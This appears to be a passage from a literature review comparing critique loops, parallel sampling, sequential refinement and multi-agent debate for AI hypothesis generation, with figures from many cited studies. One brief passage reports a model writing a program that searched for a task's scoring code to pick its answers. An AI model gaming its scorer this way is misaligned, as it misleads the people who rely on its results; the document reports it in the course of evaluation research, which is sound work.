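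A separate reviewing agent, even one that runs on the same model, may also catch some errors that a model would miss in its own work, because it receives the hypothesis as someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models responded to the same kind of error in their own output and in text from elsewhere. On school mathematics, models used nearly three times as many words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "but", after errors from elsewhere as after their own. Adding "Wait" after a model's own mistake reduced this blind spot to its own errors by 89% on average, so the models could often correct their errors but failed to start.

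### Keeping the original

Co-Scientist's Evolution agent adds each revision to the collection as a new hypothesis and leaves the original unchanged, so a worse revision doesn't replace a better original, as it can in a simple revision loop. The new version gets its own reviews and must compete in the tournament.

In the published outline, the agent starts from the five top-ranked hypotheses. It can combine, simplify or depart from them. It can also search for articles that fill gaps in an argument and make a proposal more practical.

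How much it helps to keep the original hypothesis alongside its revision depends on the judge that chooses between them. Suppose a revision is equally likely to make a hypothesis one point better or one point worse. Always accepting the revision gains nothing on average, while keeping both versions and letting a perfect judge choose gains half a point. A judge that picks the better version 60% of the time gains only a tenth of a point, and one that guesses gains nothing. Even when the judge chooses wrongly, a scientist can still go back to the original. But keeping both versions means that more and more hypotheses need reviews and matches.

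Gottweis and colleagues tested the Evolution agent on 150 GPQA Diamond questions. On 134 of them, a revised answer ranked first in the tournament. For those questions, they compared the revised answer with the highest-ranked answer that the system had generated directly. The revised answers were correct 75.4% of the time and the direct answers 70.9%, a net gain of six questions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 11 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative.

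In the other test, the task was to rediscover hypotheses from recent biology papers. The average score of the best hypothesis for each goal rose from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 1.7 for the gain. This result is more promising, but the scoring was automatic and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The highest score in a group also tends to rise with the number of hypotheses in it, so a fair test needs equal numbers of original and revised hypotheses.

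Judging by the confidence intervals, revision probably helped on the biology task and may have helped on the exam questions. Gottweis and colleagues go further than the intervals support when they call these results strong evidence that the Evolution agent is critical to quality. Neither comparison shows whether the system would have done as well by using the same computation to generate new hypotheses.

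## Sequential and parallel refinement at equal cost

A critique round takes at least two calls to the model, one to criticise and one to revise. Those calls could instead produce two new hypotheses. To find out which works better, a study has to give both methods the same budget, measured in calls, tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) or computing time. Few studies of research ideas have done so. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, programming and machine learning, where a program can check the results.

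### Four arrangements, two names

Researchers use the words "sequential" and "parallel" for four different arrangements:

| Arrangement | What each call sees | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of revisions | The previous version, or all of them, and any criticism | Sequential |
| Several ideas listed in one answer | The ideas already on the list | Sequential |
| Independent drafts, then a selection | Only the question | Parallel |
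| Several reviews of one draft at the same time | The draft, but not the other reviews | Parallel |

Each revision in a chain keeps most of the previous version and is meant to improve it, while each new entry on a list should differ from the earlier ones. Several simultaneous reviews of one draft may catch more faults than a single review, but the system still has only that draft to fix, so it doesn't explore more ideas.

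A system can also merge independent drafts instead of selecting one. *SPIRAL* (2026), which describes a way of training models to use test-time compute, treats merging as a separate kind of computation, in which the model reads several attempts and writes a final answer from them. Co-Scientist's Evolution agent does something similar when it combines top-ranked hypotheses.

### An illustration with seven calls

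The following model, with invented numbers, shows what the choice between a chain and independent drafts depends on. Suppose every hypothesis is either good or bad, a first draft is good with probability 0.2, and the system can make seven calls.

In the parallel design, the system uses six calls to write independent drafts and the seventh to select one. The probability that all six drafts are bad is 0.8⁶, or 0.26. At least one is therefore good with probability 0.74, but the system outputs a good draft only if the seventh call selects one.

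In the sequential design, the system writes one draft and uses the other six calls for three critique rounds. Each round repairs a bad hypothesis with probability *r* and spoils a good one with probability *d*. If *gₜ* is the probability that the hypothesis is good after *t* rounds, then

*gₜ₊₁ = gₜ(1 − d) + (1 − gₜ)r*

With *r* = 0.15 and *d* = 0.05, this probability rises from 0.20 to 0.31, then 0.40, then 0.47. The parallel design does better if the selector picks a good draft more than about 63% of the time when there is one (0.47/0.74). A selector choosing at random would pick a good one 27% of the time.

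The answer changes with the repair and damage rates:

| Repair rate | Damage rate | Chance that the chain ends with a good hypothesis | How often the selector must find a good draft for the parallel design to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 38% |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 54% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 83% |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 99% |

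In the top row, the repairs and damage from critique cancel out, so even a random selector does as well as the chain. In the bottom row, the reviewing agent helps so much that only a nearly perfect selector could match the chain.

An AI judge might fall well short of 63%. The best one in the TASTE study agreed with experts on 60% of pairs of proposals. If a judge preferred a good draft to a bad one in 60% of pairs, and its choices among six drafts followed the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, it would pick a good draft only 35% of the time when the six included one. To reach 63%, it would have to prefer the good draft in about 84% of pairs. But the repair rate for real hypotheses is just as uncertain, because nobody has measured how often a critique round turns a false hypothesis into a true one.

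Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation and showed that the chance of a good result approaches a ceiling of *r*/(*r* + *d*), whatever the quality of the first draft. Each round closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so the gains shrink. In the main example, the ceiling is 0.75 and the gains are 11 percentage points in the first round, 9 in the second and 7 in the third.

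They tested the theory on eight models, all now old, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. The models answered questions with known answers and then answered them again for five rounds. Repair and damage rates from a single round predicted accuracy in later rounds well.

The model treats the six drafts as independent, but they all come from one language model and share its gaps. This assumption favours the parallel design. If the language model never writes a good hypothesis for half of all questions and writes one 40% of the time for the rest, the average is still 0.2, but the probability that six drafts include a good one falls from 0.74 to 0.48. A chain would struggle with the same questions unless the reviewing agent could bring in outside information. The model also keeps the repair rate constant, which favours the chain if later revisions increasingly copy earlier ones.

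### Why chains repeat themselves

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that later answers in a chain do copy earlier ones. They published the study in April 2026 but used models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output), which worked on 30 competition mathematics problems and 167 programming problems.

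In the parallel condition, each model wrote several independent solutions. The researchers took the most common answer in mathematics and the solution that passed the most tests in programming. In the sequential condition, the model saw either its last solution or all its earlier ones and answered again, for up to eight solutions in total. Parallel sampling did better in both subjects.

Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap. One was that voting or selection gave the parallel solutions an advantage. When they applied the same procedures to the solutions in a chain, the gap sometimes narrowed but did not close.

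Another possible explanation was that earlier solutions made the input too long. To test this, the researchers put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of the programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed between 61% and 63%, so length alone was not the problem.

The remaining explanation, that chains explore less, fitted the evidence best. On a scale where 1 means identical, Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions to the programming problems had an average similarity to each other of 0.96 in a chain and 0.88 when they were independent. The models also reasoned less once they could see earlier solutions. In one chain, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions to a mathematics problem used almost the same argument and gave the same wrong answer, 147 instead of 735.

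In mathematics, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than a prompt asking the model to find and fix problems in its answer.

Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions rather than the number of tokens. Models in a chain reasoned less about each solution, so the parallel condition probably used more computation, which could account for part of its lead.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) gave sequential and parallel reasoning the same token limits and got the opposite result. It tested five open models on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, with three, six or nine attempts. Sequential reasoning scored higher in 43 of the 45 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in one. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on mathematics problems from 2025, where six sequential attempts scored 76.7% and six parallel ones scored 30.0%.

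The token limit probably explains much of this. Each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, which may be too few to finish a hard mathematics problem. In a chain, the model could continue its earlier reasoning, while each parallel attempt started over and might run out of tokens at the same point. Gu and colleagues set a much higher limit. Parallel attempts are a poor use of a budget if none is long enough to succeed, and this could also apply to hypotheses that need a long literature search.

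### How feedback changes the result

Chains do better when they receive reliable information about what went wrong. Gu and colleagues gave models the error messages from all the programming tests, including the normally hidden ones. The chain then matched parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), but not for one with 7 billion.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. In July 2026 they gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini five attempts at each of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. A single attempt succeeded 68.2% of the time on average.

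| Condition | Five independent attempts | A chain of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No test results; the model selects an independent attempt, or the chain's last attempt counts | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Test results available; any successful attempt counts | 82.0% | 87.1% |

Without test results, the independent attempts did better than the chain, even though the model had to choose among them itself. About 82% of the sets of five attempts included a success, and the model picked a successful attempt in about 88% of those sets (72.3/82.0). Random choice would have picked one in about 83% of them, and matching the chain required 85%. The model was therefore only slightly better than random, but that was enough because the chain had improved so little.

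Test results show which attempt succeeded, so the better design is the one whose next attempt is more likely to work. An agent that knows its last attempt failed can try something else. Parallel sampling still led, by 82.0% to 76.9%, when Wang and colleagues counted a single attempt from the sequential chain instead of a success in any of the five.

A system that refines hypotheses usually has no test results to use, like the models that worked without them, although its reviewing agents give it somewhat more information.

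### Listing ideas in one answer

Seeing earlier ideas doesn't always make a model repeat them. Kang and Zhang (2025), in *The Road Less Traveled*, asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to guess the locations of hidden treasure in China, naming a province, a city and a district each time. They collected 500 guesses in each of three ways:

| Guesses per answer | Number of calls | Different locations among 500 guesses |
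|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 11 |
| 5 | 100 | 22 |
| 10 | 50 | 80 |

The model often repeated the same few guesses when it made one per call, because it had no access to its earlier guesses. Listing ten in one answer let it avoid repeats within the list, so it had to produce less common guesses too.

Kang and Zhang call this "sequential sampling", the name Gu and colleagues use for a chain of answers, but the two methods have opposite effects on diversity. The instructions probably explain the difference. Kang and Zhang asked for different locations, while Gu and colleagues asked for another answer to a question with one correct answer, so repeating an answer was reasonable if it was still the model's best answer.

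The experiment counted different locations, and guessing a location is much easier than proposing a mechanism. A longer list of hypotheses could also contain more weak ones. For harder problems, Kang and Zhang had the model list several short sketches of a method, each different from the ones before, and then work out each sketch separately. They used this to train models, not to answer questions afterwards. A hypothesis system could similarly list ten mechanisms, one sentence each, and develop each in its own call, so that the mechanisms would differ but no full draft would copy another.

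### Starting in parallel and refining in sequence

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, compared chains and independent attempts at equal token budgets. The study, from October 2026, used five tasks:

- send data between cloud providers cheaply
- schedule a computing job on cheap machines that may become unavailable, without missing a deadline
- fit 26 circles into a square so that their diameters add up to as much as possible
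- find a short route through 100 cities
- write a prompt that helps a small model solve school mathematics problems

The main experiments used Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and the much older Llama 3.1 8B, with budgets from 150,000 to 2 million tokens. A program scored every attempt.

The researchers built 12 sequential designs by combining four prompts for changing a solution with three ways of choosing which earlier solutions to show the model. In the parallel condition, the model kept trying to improve the same starting solution and never saw its other attempts.

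On every task, some of the sequential designs beat the parallel one, but the best design varied with the task and the model. Most sequential designs beat parallel attempts on the route problem, but parallel attempts usually won on circle packing. These results somewhat overstate the advantage of sequential refinement, because the 12 sequential designs had 12 chances to beat the parallel one, while someone with a new problem would have to choose a design before knowing which works.

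The chains also showed mode collapse, in which a system's outputs narrow to small variations on one idea. Sakarvadia and colleagues measured the diversity of successive groups of attempts, usually 15 at a time, and found that it fell as the chains went on. The parallel attempts were more diverse. The chains probably narrowed because each prompt contained earlier solutions, which led the model to write similar ones that then went into later prompts.

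Sakarvadia and colleagues tried to keep the collection varied by rejecting new solutions that were identical or too similar to existing ones. In some versions, an AI judge decided whether the difference was meaningful. Rejecting similar solutions generally raised diversity, but it did not reliably raise scores and sometimes lowered them. ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and optimize_anything, three established systems with more elaborate ways of preserving diversity, did not consistently beat the 12 simple designs either.

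This is less surprising given that even the most successful chains eventually collapsed. Whether narrowing the search helps or harms a chain depends on the quality of the idea it has settled on. The quality of the first 15 solutions helped predict the best score a chain would reach. In Yang and colleagues' equation, the starting point stops mattering after enough rounds only if the repair rate is constant, and a chain that keeps copying a poor idea may never repair it.

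Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore split the budget. They began with independent attempts, kept up to 15 of the best, excluding near-copies, and spent the rest of the budget refining them in sequence. On average across the 12 designs, this beat both purely independent and purely sequential attempts on all five tasks, provided enough of the budget remained for refinement. For the three established systems, starting from the single best early attempt raised the final score by 2% to 21% without increasing the total budget.

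The switch came once the best score had stopped improving for 10% or 25% of the budget, depending on the task. These thresholds were chosen after seeing the results of the parallel attempts, so the rule might work less well on a new task.

A mixture also does slightly better in the seven-call model. It uses the seven calls for four drafts, one selection and one critique round. With the main repair and damage rates and a judge that is right on 84% of pairs, it ends with a good hypothesis 48% of the time, compared with 47% for a purely sequential or purely parallel design.

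It is unclear how much of this carries over to hypotheses, which rarely have automatic scores. In these tasks, the program could always use the scores to identify the best early attempts and to keep the best solution if a revision made it worse. A hypothesis system would have to rely on an AI judge, and might spend the rest of its budget refining the 15 ideas that best fit the judge's biases. Mode collapse would also be more dangerous, because the system couldn't determine whether the idea it had settled on was good.

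Even an automatic score can mislead. On the cloud task, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a program that searched for the scoring code and tried to use it to pick its answers. Sakarvadia and colleagues excluded scores that were too high to be genuine.

### Whether parallel workers should share results

Another way to combine the two approaches is to run several chains at once and let them exchange results. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that does this as it attempts tasks from past machine-learning competitions. Each agent has its own graphics processor (GPU). It takes one or two promising solutions from a shared collection, improves or combines them, and returns the result.

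The researchers used Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 competitions and scored the system by its percentile among the entries. With the same total GPU time, eight workers were slightly behind one worker at first, because they spent the early hours building a varied collection. The eight workers were 3.1 percentile points ahead after 24 GPU-hours and 7.5 points ahead after 144.

Parallel workers had to share their solutions to do much better than a single worker. After 72 hours, eight workers that shared solutions reached an average percentile of 76.0. Eight workers that started from scratch each time reached 65.2, and a single worker that built on its own solutions reached 63.5 with an eighth of the GPU time. Independent attempts found decent solutions quickly and then stopped improving.

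Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula for dividing a GPU-time budget between the number of workers and how long they run. The best number of workers grows with the square root of the total GPU time, so with four times the budget, twice as many workers should run for twice as long. For 144 GPU-hours, the formula gives nine workers running for 16 hours. They present this as a property of their own system, not as a general rule.

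Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, compared different structures on a smaller problem. In March 2026 they had agents running on GLM-4.6V and GLM-4.7 edit a program that trains a small language model. A change counted as an improvement if the trained model predicted text better. The study compared a single agent with two kinds of group:

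- In the parallel group, three workers edited separate copies of the program and tested their changes. If more than one change helped, a coordinator tried to merge them.
- In the relay, experts on the model's structure, its training schedule and its efficiency took turns editing one copy, with six turns before each test.

With five minutes for each training run, the parallel group found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the relay found three. The single agent improved at first and then levelled off. Shen and colleagues conclude that parallel workers suit broad, simple searches and relays suit complex changes.

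The two groups did not have equal budgets, however. The parallel group could test three changes plus a merged version in every round, while the relay normally tested one change. If every change reached testing, the parallel group found 7 improvements in about 150 tests and the relay found 3 in 50. Those numbers are too small to show which group used its training time better.

The parallel workers' edits were also less varied than the relay's. The workers repeatedly shrank the same part of the model, while the relay's experts changed several parts together. Although the workers edited independently within a round, each round began with the best program so far, so their edits also built on one another over the 50 rounds. The relay's expert roles may also have directed attention to different parts of the program. Shen and colleagues base this comparison of variety on examples, so it is weaker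 evidence than the diversity measurements in Sakarvadia and colleagues' study.

### Tests on research ideas

*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on research ideas. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote ideas on seven AI topics, such as bias, factuality and uncertainty. Each run began with ten papers and produced five ideas, and 20 runs for each combination of topic and design gave 7,000 ideas in total.

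Ueda and colleagues varied the number of critics, the number of critique rounds and the agents' personas, which were prompts that assigned expertise in, for example, physics and AI. The baseline was one round of self-criticism by an ordinary "AI researcher".

Diversity here is the share of ideas left after a program removed near-duplicates. For quality, GPT-4 compared proposals from each alternative design with baseline proposals in a tournament. The table shows the share of top-ranked proposals that came from the alternative design, so 0.50 is a tie. The number of calls is derived from the description of each design.

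| Design | Calls for five ideas | Share left after removing duplicates | Share of top 10 | Share of top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 1 | 0.69 | – | – |
| One critic, one round (baseline) | 3 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Two critics | 4 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Three critics | 5 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Four critics | 6 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Two rounds | 5 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Three rounds | 7 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
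| Four rounds | 9 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Critic with a specialist persona | 3 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Proposer with a specialist persona | 3 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The specialist critic had the best quality result, with 55% of the top ten, and four rounds gave the fewest duplicates. But the quality differences are too small to be conclusive. With ten proposals on each of seven topics, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points even if the comparisons were independent. For the top 40, it is about 6 points. None of the designs was clearly better or worse than the baseline, so using seven or nine calls instead of three had no measurable benefit with GPT-4.

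Two of the designs, three critics with one revision and one critic with two rounds, happen to use five calls each. In both, 80% of ideas remained after duplicates were removed, and the two designs had equal shares of the top 40. The two-round design did slightly better in the top ten, but well within the margin of error. With five calls, there is no sign that it matters whether the criticism comes all at once or over two rounds.

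Ueda and colleagues recommend combining three critics with two or three rounds, but none of their designs used multiple critics over multiple rounds. They also conclude that greater variety among the critics made the ideas more feasible, although they report no separate measure of feasibility.

The increase in diversity from 0.77 to 0.85 after three rounds is compatible with the finding that chains collapse, because Ueda and colleagues compared the finished ideas from many chains, while Sakarvadia and colleagues compared successive attempts within a chain. Separate chains can become more different from each other even if each one settles on a single idea. In Byun and colleagues' runs, for instance, different chains often reached different mechanisms from the same opening hypothesis, whether they had one critique round or five.

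Some of the increase may also come from added detail. The critics' instructions covered missing datasets, measurements, prompts and test cases, and whether a student could finish the project in two months. The duplicate filter would rate two similar ideas as less alike once each named its own dataset. The critics were not told to check whether an idea was new or likely to work, so the study is a limited test of what critique could do.

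Critique also produces fewer distinct ideas per model call. Without critique, seven calls could produce 35 ideas. If 69% remained after removing duplicates, about 24 would be left, compared with about four from three critique rounds. Duplicates would become more common in a larger set, but the gap is wide. Whether the best of those 24 would be as good as the best of the four depends on the selector, and Ueda and colleagues don't compare the quality of criticised and uncriticised ideas. In AgentIdeaBench, the closest test on hypotheses, choosing the best of three separate drafts did at least as well as critique, according to AI judges.

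*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (Zhang, 2026) compared selection and revision on a shared set of ideas. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model from 2024, wrote 16 ideas on each of ten topics and also served as the judge. An idea counted as strong if it scored at least 6.

| Treatment | Strong, distinct ideas per run | Tokens used | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ideas, unchanged | 0 | 61,000 | 3.9 |
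| Ideas selected by ranking, unchanged | 0 | 77,000 | 2.7 |
| All final ideas revised | 21.8 | 115,000 | 6.4 |
| Four random ideas per topic revised | 22.2 | 105,000 | 6.0 |
| Four promising and varied ideas per topic revised | 23.7 | 105,000 | 6.2 |

Here revision was essential, and selection alone brought no improvement. This is partly because the scoring guide rewarded proposals for naming a method, a dataset, a baseline and a way to measure success. First drafts often lacked these details, and revision could add them without improving the underlying idea. In a smaller check, judges from other model families also preferred the revised ideas, though they disagreed about the best way to choose ideas for revision.

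The ranked ideas scored lower on average than the unranked ones, so the ranking was worse than no selection. Choosing four varied ideas to revise worked only slightly better than choosing four at random. With a selector this weak, most of the benefit came from revising some ideas, and the choice of ideas mattered much less.

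## Several agents compared with a single model

A single model can revise a draft repeatedly or write several independent drafts. Separate agents for proposing, reviewing and ranking hypotheses are worth using only if they do better than a single model with the same resources.

### What a fair comparison needs

A study can credit better results to the team's structure only if it meets five conditions:

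- Both sides use the same base model. Otherwise, a newer model could account for the result.
- Both can spend the same number of tokens.
- Both can search the same sources. In the FIG-MAC experiment, access to literature alone added more to the novelty scores than the team structure alone.
- Both submit outputs of the same length and format, because judges may reward length or recognise a system by its layout.
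- The judges don't know which system produced which output.

Token use is the hardest of these to equalise. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counts everything that any agent writes, including hidden reasoning, tool requests and messages to other agents, and caps the total for each run. It criticises the looser matching in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, an influential 2025 study by Kim, Gu and colleagues. That study matched the average number of reasoning tokens per run, at about 4,800, but a team with a coordinator averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

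A single agent and a team with the same reasoning limit may use different amounts of it. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that Gemini 2.5 stopped reasoning well short of its limit when it answered in a single call. A team with the same total limit made several calls and wrote more visible reasoning. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to consider different interpretations of the question before answering, its accuracy often rose.

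If several agents and a single model use different amounts of compute, the extra compute may be why the side with more of it wins. The comparison is still informative if the other side wins.

### Economists rank reports on their own papers

Havranek and Irsova (2026) built two debate systems, mad-research and paper-workshop, for *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* They expected both to beat a single pass by a frontier model. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis to suit the results.

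For 44 economics meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier research, the researchers who wrote them ranked three AI reports on their own paper by how useful they were for improving it. The researchers did not know which system had written which report, and all the reports had the same length and template.

The authors preferred the single pass. On average, they ranked it 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked all three reports without ties, the average ranks were about 1.59 for the single pass, 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research. With no overall preference, each would have averaged 2.

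Paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass, so it did not lose for lack of computation. Holding all reports to the same length may have put the debate systems at a disadvantage, since a system that finds more flaws has no room to list them. But it also kept the authors from rewarding a report for being long.

AI judges gave a different result. If Havranek and Irsova had relied on Gemini, the only judge whose model family had written none of the reports, they would have concluded that the expensive system, paper-workshop, was the best of the three. This matters for other evidence on simulated peer review because many studies use AI judges to show that a team's output is better.

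The disagreement over human reviews was even wider. Authors who remembered their journal's referee report usually placed it above all three AI reports and never last, while three AI judges almost always placed it last. In this part of the comparison, the authors knew which report was the journal's, and many had probably already revised their papers in response to it. Still, the result is a reason for caution about King and Worthington's finding that AI reviews beat human ones, which rested mainly on an AI judge.

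The experiment measured how useful authors found feedback on finished papers in one field. An author may undervalue a criticism that is correct but unwelcome, and other debate systems might do better than the two tested. Havranek and Irsova limit their conclusion to economics meta-analyses.

### Co-Scientist against three single models

The closest human test of a full hypothesis system is the expert evaluation of Co-Scientist. Biomedical experts assessed results for 11 of the research goals they had written. They compared Co-Scientist's output with that of Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental and OpenAI's o1, without knowing which system had produced each result. They ranked the four outputs from 1 (best) to 4 and rated each for novelty and impact on a five-point scale.

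Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36, and the highest ratings, at 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. But an average system would rank 2.5. Over the 11 goals, Co-Scientist's ranks add up to 26, compared with 27.5 for an average system, so it led by only 1.5 places in total.

Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 is no evidence that the experts preferred it. If they had ranked the four systems' outputs at random, Co-Scientist would have averaged 2.36 or better about 39% of the time, and the top system would typically have averaged about 2.1. The ratings for novelty and impact may be more informative, but they come from at most seven people, and Gottweis and colleagues themselves call them subjective.

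The comparison also did not use equal budgets. Co-Scientist used far more computation than a single model uses for one answer, and it could search the literature throughout. A fairer comparison would have given Gemini 2.0 the same search tool and enough tokens to write many hypotheses and pick one. The experts did not assess o3-mini-high or DeepSeek-R1, which had been competitive in the Elo tournament with much less computation. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

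### Debate on questions with known answers

Researchers have tested debate much more thoroughly on exam questions than on research hypotheses. In a typical multi-agent debate, several agents answer independently, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A vote or a summarising agent then produces the final answer.

In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, an analysis published by the ICLR conference, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared five debate systems with two simpler methods on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. In the first method, chain-of-thought prompting, a single agent is told to reason step by step. The second, self-consistency, samples several such answers and takes the most common one, so it uses more computation without discussion.

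With GPT-4o-mini, a debate system beat chain-of-thought prompting in only 6 of 45 comparisons. It beat self-consistency in 3 of the 35 comparisons where both had a score. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, debate beat self-consistency in 6 of 35 comparisons. Adding agents or debate rounds did not reliably improve results.

Some of these losses reflect poor designs. One system, which did worst on most of the benchmarks, tells a "devil" agent to contradict whatever an "angel" agent says. Another needs answers in a strict format, which Llama often failed to follow. Zhang, Cui and colleagues also suggest that most benchmark questions depend on a single piece of knowledge, which leaves little to debate.

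Both models are now obsolete, but later studies of other models mostly agree. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) had three agents debate for three rounds, using 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of four tasks, and it corrected more answers than it spoiled, mostly in the first exchange. But it had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers, the same number that a debate produces, and on common-sense questions the vote did 2.3 points better.

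*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) separated the effect of discussion from that of revision. Some agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, and others revised after reading their peers' answers. The paper also tested a single agent with a much larger token limit and an instruction to work carefully, try several approaches and check the result. The table shows accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions, with tokens used in brackets.

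| Model | One agent, normal prompt | One agent, careful prompt | Revision in isolation | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.3% (253) | 66.7% (619) | 66.7% (6,170) | 60.7% (17,401) |
| Ministral | 53.7% (786) | 70.0% (1,536) | 65.3% (12,831) | 62.0% (28,631) |
| Llama | 46.0% (290) | 46.7% (1,408) | 47.7% (7,009) | 45.0% (18,723) |

For all three models, debate cost the most and did worse than revision in isolation. With a better prompt, a single agent matched the best team method for Qwen and beat all of them for Ministral, at a small fraction of the cost. A study that gives its team detailed instructions but its single agent a short prompt could miss the effect of a better prompt.

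*Think More or Read More?* (2026) tested two models with 7 billion parameters and found that, at equal token counts, debate beat a single long chain of reasoning by 4.9 and 9.9 points on school mathematics. Self-consistency gained about as much without any messages between agents, and its gap with debate never exceeded the margin of error at any of six budgets. The benefit came from making several attempts, as it often did in the comparisons of parallel and sequential refinement.

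These results may not carry over fully to hypotheses. Self-consistency selects the most common answer, but ten hypotheses about a disease will rarely be identical. If a single model writes ten hypotheses, a judge has to choose among them, and AI judges are unreliable at that. Discussion among agents might therefore be more useful for hypotheses than for exam questions, if it helps to identify the best one.

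### When a team can know more

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect little from dividing the work. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write from that material. Because the messages come from *C*, they can't contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

*I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)*

Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. An ideal reader of *C* would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*, and a summary passed from one agent to the next can lose information but cannot add any.

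Unlike the ideal reader that the inequality assumes, real models overlook material in long or cluttered inputs, so a team that filters the material first may do better than one agent that receives all of it. The inequality also assumes that the team has nothing beyond *C*. A literature search can give the team more, but a single agent with the same search tool could find the same papers.

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of team equal limits on reasoning tokens. They tested Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output on questions that required combining several facts. Except at the smallest limit, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. With 500 reasoning tokens, it averaged 39.0% correct, compared with 38.0% for debate and 37.6% for a relay of agents.

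Kim, Gu and colleagues found larger differences when agents had to use tools and respond to the results. Across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, performance ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent to 70.0% worse. The largest improvement was in financial analysis, which agents working under a coordinator can split into separate parts, and the largest decline was in planning a long series of dependent steps in a game. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

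Generating hypotheses has elements of both tasks. Several agents can read different parts of a literature at once, but each step in a causal mechanism depends on earlier ones, so splitting the steps among agents may break the argument. The study's statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it predicts performance only roughly, even for the tasks the study covered.

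Mixing models is another way to give a team more knowledge. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini agents debate Llama 3.1 70B agents, accuracy on a general-knowledge test reached 88.2%, compared with 75.0% when GPT-4o-mini agents debated each other and 84.2% when Llama agents did. Replacing one of three Llama agents with an older, weaker Claude Haiku lowered accuracy to 70.0%. On a programming test, the best mixed team scored 77.4%, better than either model debating copies of itself but no better than GPT-4o-mini's 78.1% with chain-of-thought prompting alone.

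### Whether agents change their minds

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested in September 2026 whether objections, which can make a transcript look like careful scrutiny, go along with changes of position. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 political and social questions, each with a fixed list of answers. Some groups used copies of one model, some used three versions of GPT-5.6, and some mixed GPT-5.6 with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. For each turn, the program told the agent to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

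The instruction had a large effect on what the agents wrote but little effect on their final answers. Agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. In every type of group, the final answer matched the initial one in at least 92% of cases.

Qian did not measure whether debate improves answers, and keeping an opinion on a political question is not a mistake. The result also seems to conflict with Byun and colleagues' study, in which one round of critique often changed the mechanism. The difference is probably due to the task, since a proposing agent is told to revise its hypothesis in response to criticism, while Qian's agents each gave their own opinion.

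*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate can lower accuracy because agents accept persuasive but incorrect reasoning. For debate to be useful, agents need to accept good arguments and resist bad ones, and a hostile tone doesn't show that they can do either.

### Evidence in favour of teams

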